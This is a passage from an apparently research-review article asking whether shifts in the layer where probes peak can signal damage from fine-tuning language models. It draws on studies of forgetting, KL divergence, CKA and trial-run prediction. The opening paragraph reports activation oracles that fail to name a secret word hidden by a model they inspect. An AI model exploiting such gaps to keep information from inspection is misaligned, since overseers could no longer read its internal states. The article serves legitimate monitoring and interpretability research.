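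Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe a similar gap in activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The other model was hiding a secret word. An oracle trained on an ordinary model's activations named the word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it in only 35% of cases, although probes could still decode the word inside these oracles.

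### Text positions and the answer position

Whether a probe detects such changes can depend on which token's vector it uses. A token's vector cannot draw on later tokens. In Laubrock's main prompt, the text comes before the question, and the model produces its answer from the last token. If fine-tuning changes only how the question and the answer cue draw on the text, the vectors at the text positions stay the same, and no probe at those positions can detect the change.

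Laubrock located the change by copying activations between checkpoints at layer 16 of 32. On the textbook summaries, Apertus's answers had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model did not help (d′ = −0.11), but copying its activations for the question that followed the text brought d′ back to 0.41.

The text positions sometimes matter. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations carried between 30 and 64% of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. From layer 20 upwards, the same replacement had no effect because the relevant information had already reached the later tokens.

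The evidence that text representations stay intact is also weaker than it looks. Probes from one checkpoint worked well on the other at the text positions, but they had the highest possible score in 89% of the measurements on textbook summaries and 67% of those on newspaper segments. A probe with the highest possible score can lose some of its margin before its score falls. Only the chats were a sensitive test, and the largest drop there was 0.16.

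Decodability did fall at the last token. The table shows how much the d′ of refitted probes changed with post-training, averaged over the upper third of the layers.

| Model | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.57 | −0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.41 | −0.70 |

Qwen3 lost 0.38 on the textbook summaries. Apertus lost 0.26 on the chats and gained 0.43 on the newspaper segments, and OLMo 2 showed no decline.

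This is the best evidence in the study that a depth profile could detect the change. If the peak for authorship lies in the upper third of the layers, a loss there could move the peak to an earlier layer. In the same model, the peak would then shift at the last token but not at the text tokens. Laubrock did not report peak layers, so it is unknown whether this happened.

Even at the last token, the loss of decodability did not correspond to the damage to the answers. OLMo 2's answers got worse on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but its probe scores did not fall. Gemma 3 12B's probe scores fell by 0.57 on the newspaper segments, while its answers there stayed near chance (d′ of −0.02 before and 0.07 after).

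A developer looking for this kind of damage would need to probe prompts that ask the question, at the token where the model answers. Many truth probes use the last token of a bare statement, so they cannot detect a change in how the model uses the statement to answer a question.

### Spurious forgetting

A model can also stop answering questions correctly and later recover. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

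Zheng and colleagues retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when retraining started from the checkpoint at step 150, and to 96% when it started from the end of training. The model could not have relearned the facts in the test half from this retraining, so it had kept them. It had lost what the researchers call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

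By their account, the first 150 steps mostly undo the weight changes that had taught the model to answer the original questions. They consider the lowest layers central because changes to the activations seemed to start there and spread upwards. Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%, so freezing solves only part of the problem.

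In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns and other attributes came from separate sets of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes all came from B's set. The model's recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

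They explain this with a simplified network in which the vector for fact $i$ has a part $\mu$ that it shares with all other facts and a part $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Because of the shared part, training on new facts also moves the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact $a$, approximately by

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all come from one set, the error signals point the same way and every old fact shifts toward that set. The facts about A then lose out to the new answers. If the new answers come from both sets, the signals largely cancel, and the model forgets only gradually.

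The recovery depends on normalization, the step that rescales each vector to a standard length. As the common shift grows, normalization shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps training at first, because the distinguishing parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them too. Training then reverses the shift, and the old facts become accessible again. In versions of the network without normalization, the old facts never recovered. The slow decline at the end comes from a build-up of small changes specific to each fact.

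Refitted probes would not detect the common shift. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation at a layer, a linear probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = w \cdot h + (b + w \cdot c)$$

A refitted probe absorbs the extra term into its constant and works as well as before, so the model's recall can collapse while the depth profile stays exactly the same. In the slow decline, by contrast, changes specific to individual facts can make those facts harder to decode. This could move the profile's peak if some layers were affected more than others, but Palit and colleagues measured these changes only at a point just before the output.

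In their transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose names hint at the manufacturer. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. This is good causal evidence that much of the loss was reversible, but it comes from one small model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

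### Which kinds of damage could move the peak?

A peak shift can detect damage only if fine-tuning changes the concept's decodability at the tested token by different amounts at different layers.

| Kind of damage | Example | Effect on the peak with refitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads information it still represents | OLMo 2 on chats after training on news | None expected |
| All activations at a layer shift together | Collapse of old facts during fine-tuning | None |
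| The concept fades in the upper layers at the last token | Authorship in Gemma 3 | Possibly earlier at the last token, none at the text tokens |
| The concept fades evenly at every layer | Halving d′ in the three-layer example | None, although the peak gets lower |
| The concept fades at some layers only | Distance in the robot model | Moves if the old peak layer loses enough |

Damage that doesn't shift the peak may also be the easiest to repair. In several of these experiments, an ability that had vanished from a model's answers returned after brief retraining or a small edit to the weights. If a model starts to fail a test but its decodability profile hasn't changed, it is therefore worth trying light retraining before discarding the model. The model is still damaged, though, because it gives users wrong answers.

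## Would a peak shift warn better than simpler checks?

No published evidence suggests that a peak shift would warn better than simpler checks. A developer can already test the fine-tuned model's abilities, measure its loss on general text, compare its output probabilities with the original model's, or compare the two models' activations. Researchers have tested several of these checks as predictors of forgetting, with mixed results, but they have not tested the peak shift this way.

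### What each check costs and can miss

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Questions with known answers, and often long generated replies | Abilities that no test covers |
| Loss on general text | Ordinary text and one model | Damage to rarely used skills |
| Divergence of output probabilities | Prompts and both models | Whether the changed answers are worse |
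| Activation similarity (CKA) | A few hundred unlabelled inputs and both models | Small changes that remove one concept |
| Peak shift | Labelled examples of each concept, probes at every layer of both models, and control runs | Equal damage at all layers, or damage to readout alone |

Measuring the peak shift takes little compute, because the models only have to process short statements. Most of the work is in the labelling and the control runs.

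Capability tests are the only check here that measures damage directly, but a developer has to pick the right ones. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 invented news passages. The model's score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 for following instructions and from 49.9 to 24.5 on hard maths problems. It fell only from 30.3 to 28.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a developer who ran that test alone would have missed most of the damage.

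This fine-tuning generally did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most. Across seven tests, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the gain and the loss are both measured from the same post-trained score, so a lucky score inflates both. But luck can't explain gains of more than 20 points, so it makes sense to start by testing the skills that came from post-training.

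Loss on general text takes less work to measure, but it averages over all tokens. If an ability matters for 1% of tokens and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.01. Even a severe failure can stay hidden, as it did when the speech models briefly stopped transcribing properly with almost no change in loss.

### Does output divergence predict forgetting?

The best case for a simple check comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task:

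$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. The check needs no data about the old abilities.

They first tested it on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for changes in weights and 55% for changes in activations.

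An intervention strengthened the result. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many sets of labels would have taught the task perfectly. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set that required the smallest KL divergence. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than training on arbitrary correct labels.

In a language model with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Both figures measure how well a curve fits the runs it was based on, so predictions for new runs would probably be worse.

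Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) later found a weaker relationship. In *Retaining by Doing*, they trained Llama and Qwen chat models on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Five of their runs show why the correlation was not higher. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and a negative fall is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Training method | KL divergence | Average fall on other tests (points) |
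|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

A threshold low enough to catch the Qwen run would also flag both reinforcement learning runs, which did no harm. KL divergence did better within a single model and task, where reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six comparisons. So KL divergence, like the peak shift, probably needs a separate threshold for each setting.

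Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence predicted forgetting in two models, and found correlations between −0.55 and +0.54. The correlations were positive after training on news and mostly negative after training on biomedical text. Each came from only six runs, so it would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be statistically significant. These results are therefore weak evidence either way.

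### Activation similarity and other geometric measures

CKA did very well in a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP 48 times, on either satellite images or pet photographs, and measured how much of its accuracy on a general image test remained. Xia computed CKA on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task and averaged it over all 12 layers.

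The rank correlation between CKA and retained accuracy was 0.96, and had already reached that level after the first of six passes through the data. It was 0.95 on two further datasets, which Xia added after fixing the analysis. Testing the model directly on 1,000 labelled images after the first pass gave a correlation of 0.97, so CKA did almost as well without any labels.

These correlations probably overstate how useful CKA would be in practice. The highest learning rate was 33 times the lowest, and higher rates generally both lowered CKA and increased forgetting, but a developer usually chooses between more similar runs. Within a single dataset and training method, the average correlation was 0.79. Among the satellite runs with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, choosing by CKA gave a model that kept 50% of its general accuracy, compared with 41% for a random choice.

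There is less evidence for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared activations on Wikipedia paragraphs using a variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which also caused more forgetting. This agrees with Xia's result, but the study compared only two training methods.

Large internal changes can also accompany small output changes. Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* describes short fine-tuning runs on four kinds of text. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, advertising copy changed internal features the most and outputs the least, while instruction data did the reverse. The rank correlation between the two kinds of change was −0.80, but with only four runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third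 of the time. The post reports no capability tests, so it can't show which measure better indicates damage.

Some geometric measures predict little. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and studied the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Their main measure was its effective rank:

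$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix divided by the sum of them all. $R$ is high when the matrix uses many directions about equally and low when a few dominate.

They fine-tuned the models on Python code and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the original kind of text. Forgetting was largely independent of effective rank. Performance was also not reliably predicted by the similarity between the matrix's rows or by a measure of how evenly the rows spread over all directions. Loss on familiar text predicted loss on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did.

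This doesn't contradict Xia's result, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured one matrix before fine-tuning, while CKA compares a model before and after. But it shows how a geometric measure can mislead. Larger batches raised the effective rank without reliably improving the model, so the rank partly reflected the training settings, and a peak shift could too.

### Predicting the result from a short trial run

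A developer can also estimate the final result from a short trial run. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict a model's final MMLU score from a description of the dataset and statistics from a trial run of 100 training steps, such as how fast the loss falls, how large the gradients are and how far the weights move. They trained the predictor on earlier runs and tested it on 370 others. Of its predictions, 95.1% were within 3 percentage points of the true score.

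The main drawback is that the predictor needs a collection of past runs. The study used more than 1,300, mostly on one Qwen2.5 model, and a developer with a different model might have to build a new collection. The predictor also forecasts only the benchmark it was trained on, and an error of 3 points could hide mild damage. Still, a peak shift would have to improve on this kind of early warning.

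### Does the direction of a change matter more than its size?

Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a casebook of training runs, that the direction in which a model's internal states move is a better guide to its capability than how far they move. If so, knowing whether a peak moved to an earlier or later layer could be more useful than knowing how many layers it moved.

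One of the book's own cases shows why relying on direction is risky. During reinforcement learning on maths, a 30-billion-parameter model's internal states moved away from those of the base model until step 100, while its validation accuracy rose. By step 125 they had turned back toward the base model, yet accuracy stayed high. A rule that stopped training at the turn would have ended a successful run. Verma therefore recommends tracking the direction over the whole run and checking it against validation accuracy. Verma also warns that comparisons across datasets or training methods can only suggest hypotheses.

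Xia found a similar problem with a different signed measure, the change in how widely CLIP spreads its attention over an image after fine-tuning. Within one dataset and training method, the measure correlated strongly with forgetting, averaging 0.86 if the correlation's sign is ignored, but that sign differed between settings. When Xia fixed the sign in advance, the average fell to 0.39, about half of CKA's. In two sets of satellite runs, attention changed by almost exactly the same amount, but one set kept 41% of the model's general accuracy and the other kept 86%.

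The direction of a peak shift may be just as hard to interpret, since successful training has moved peaks both ways.

### Probe depth and damage from quantization

The closest example of using probe depth for prediction comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In a small test with one random seed, probes on BERT did best at layer 4 for parts of speech and at layer 5 for names. The researcher then coarsely rounded the weights of one layer at a time and measured each probe's accuracy again at its peak layer. Accuracy fell when the rounded layer was at or just before the peak, but rounding later layers did not reduce it.

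The second half of that result had to be true, because rounding layer 8 cannot change the activations at layer 4. The same applies to a follow-up on a 36-layer Qwen2.5 model, where the peaks were at layers 4, 8 and 11. Between 25 and 32 layers tested as safe to round, which is exactly the number of layers above each peak.

A comparison of ways to allocate precision is more informative. With an average of 5 bits per weight, giving 8 bits to the layers chosen by the probes and 2 bits to the rest preserved 99 to 100% of accuracy on three new datasets. Giving every layer the same precision preserved only 16 to 41%. So a depth profile can help show which layers a narrow task needs. This is a different problem from detecting damage after fine-tuning, and the researcher doubts the method would work for general knowledge.

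The same test included one peak shift. Fine-tuning BERT to recognize names moved the peak for names to the last layers and left the other peaks in place. The model was learning exactly that task, so treating the shift as a warning would probably have been a false alarm.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs do damage, and the peak shifts in 70% of the damaging runs and 30% of the others.

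| | Peak shifts | Peak stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging runs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 alarms are correct, so a model that triggers an alarm has about a 21% chance of being damaged, roughly double the 10% rate among all models. Without an alarm, the chance is 4.5%. If the developer ran capability tests only after an alarm, they would skip 660 rounds of testing but miss 30 damaged models.

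A weak sign can still be useful alongside a better one. Suppose a simple capability test catches 90% of the damaged models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 135 models, of which 90 (67%) are damaged. If the developer then keeps only the flagged models whose peak has also shifted, about 77 remain, of which 63 (82%) are damaged, but the developer misses 27 more damaged models.

That improvement depends on the two signs' errors being unrelated. If heavy but harmless training tends to trigger both, the peak shift adds less. A useful experiment therefore has to measure what the peak shift adds to the simpler checks.

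### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment needs many fine-tuned models whose damage is known and varies in severity. A reasonable design would have these parts:

1. Take four unrelated model families and three kinds of potentially damaging training, such as long training on a narrow task, training on wrong answers and training on harmful requests. Run each at four levels of severity with three random seeds, which makes 144 runs.
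2. Pair each run with a control that uses harmless data and the same learning rate, number of steps and training method. In some pairs, use the same new data in both runs but mix examples of older tasks into the control, so that forgetting varies while the new task stays the same.
3. Before training, fix the concepts, prompts, token positions and alarm thresholds. The concepts should include truth, harmfulness and something unrelated to either, such as parts of speech.
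4. Define damage by a fall on capability tests that played no part in choosing the thresholds. A harmless-looking control that loses abilities counts as damaged.
5. Measure the peak shift and the simpler checks several times during training, as well as at the end.

The main analysis would predict damage from all the checks together:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{damage}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 K + \beta_3 C + \beta_4 T + \beta_5 H + \beta_6 S$$

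Here $L$ is the change in loss on general text, $K$ is the KL divergence, $C$ is CKA and $T$ is the change on a short capability test. $H$ is the change in the peak's height and $S$ is the size of its shift in layers. The researchers would fit the model on three of the four families, predict damage in the fourth, and repeat this until each family had been left out once. They would then do the same without $S$ and compare the two sets of predictions.

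The 288 runs would take only about 860 GPU-hours at the roughly 3 GPU-hours per run that Luo, Long and colleagues give for their Qwen2.5 model, although larger models or full fine-tuning would take more. The estimates would still be rough, because runs that differ only in their random seed are not independent. If all 48 damaging set-ups did harm and the true detection rate was 70%, the 95% interval would run from about 57 to 83%.

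The results would support using a peak shift as a warning sign if peaks moved more in damaged models than in their matched controls, and if including $S$ improved predictions for the held-out families. To give an early warning, the peak would also have to move before the short capability test got worse. If the shift predicted damage on its own but added nothing once the predictive model included the peak's height or KL divergence, developers could use those measures instead.

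The case for using peak shifts as a warning sign would be weaker if they were just as common in harmless controls, or if the peak stayed in the same layer in many damaged models. If the sign worked in only one model family, it would need calibration for every new model, which would remove much of its practical value.

### What to do about a peak shift for now

A developer who sees a shift should first rule out measurement error and check whether the peak is also lower. They should then run capability tests, starting with skills the model gained in post-training, and compare the results with those from a harmless fine-tuning run of the same length. If the abilities are intact, the shift alone is not a good reason to discard the model.

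It is not a good reason to stop training early either. Verma describes a run that someone stopped at about step 50 because its outputs had become less varied, which looked like a sign of collapse. After they resumed it, validation accuracy rose from 0.586 to 0.653 by step 70, and the run ended with the best validation results of any method Verma compared.
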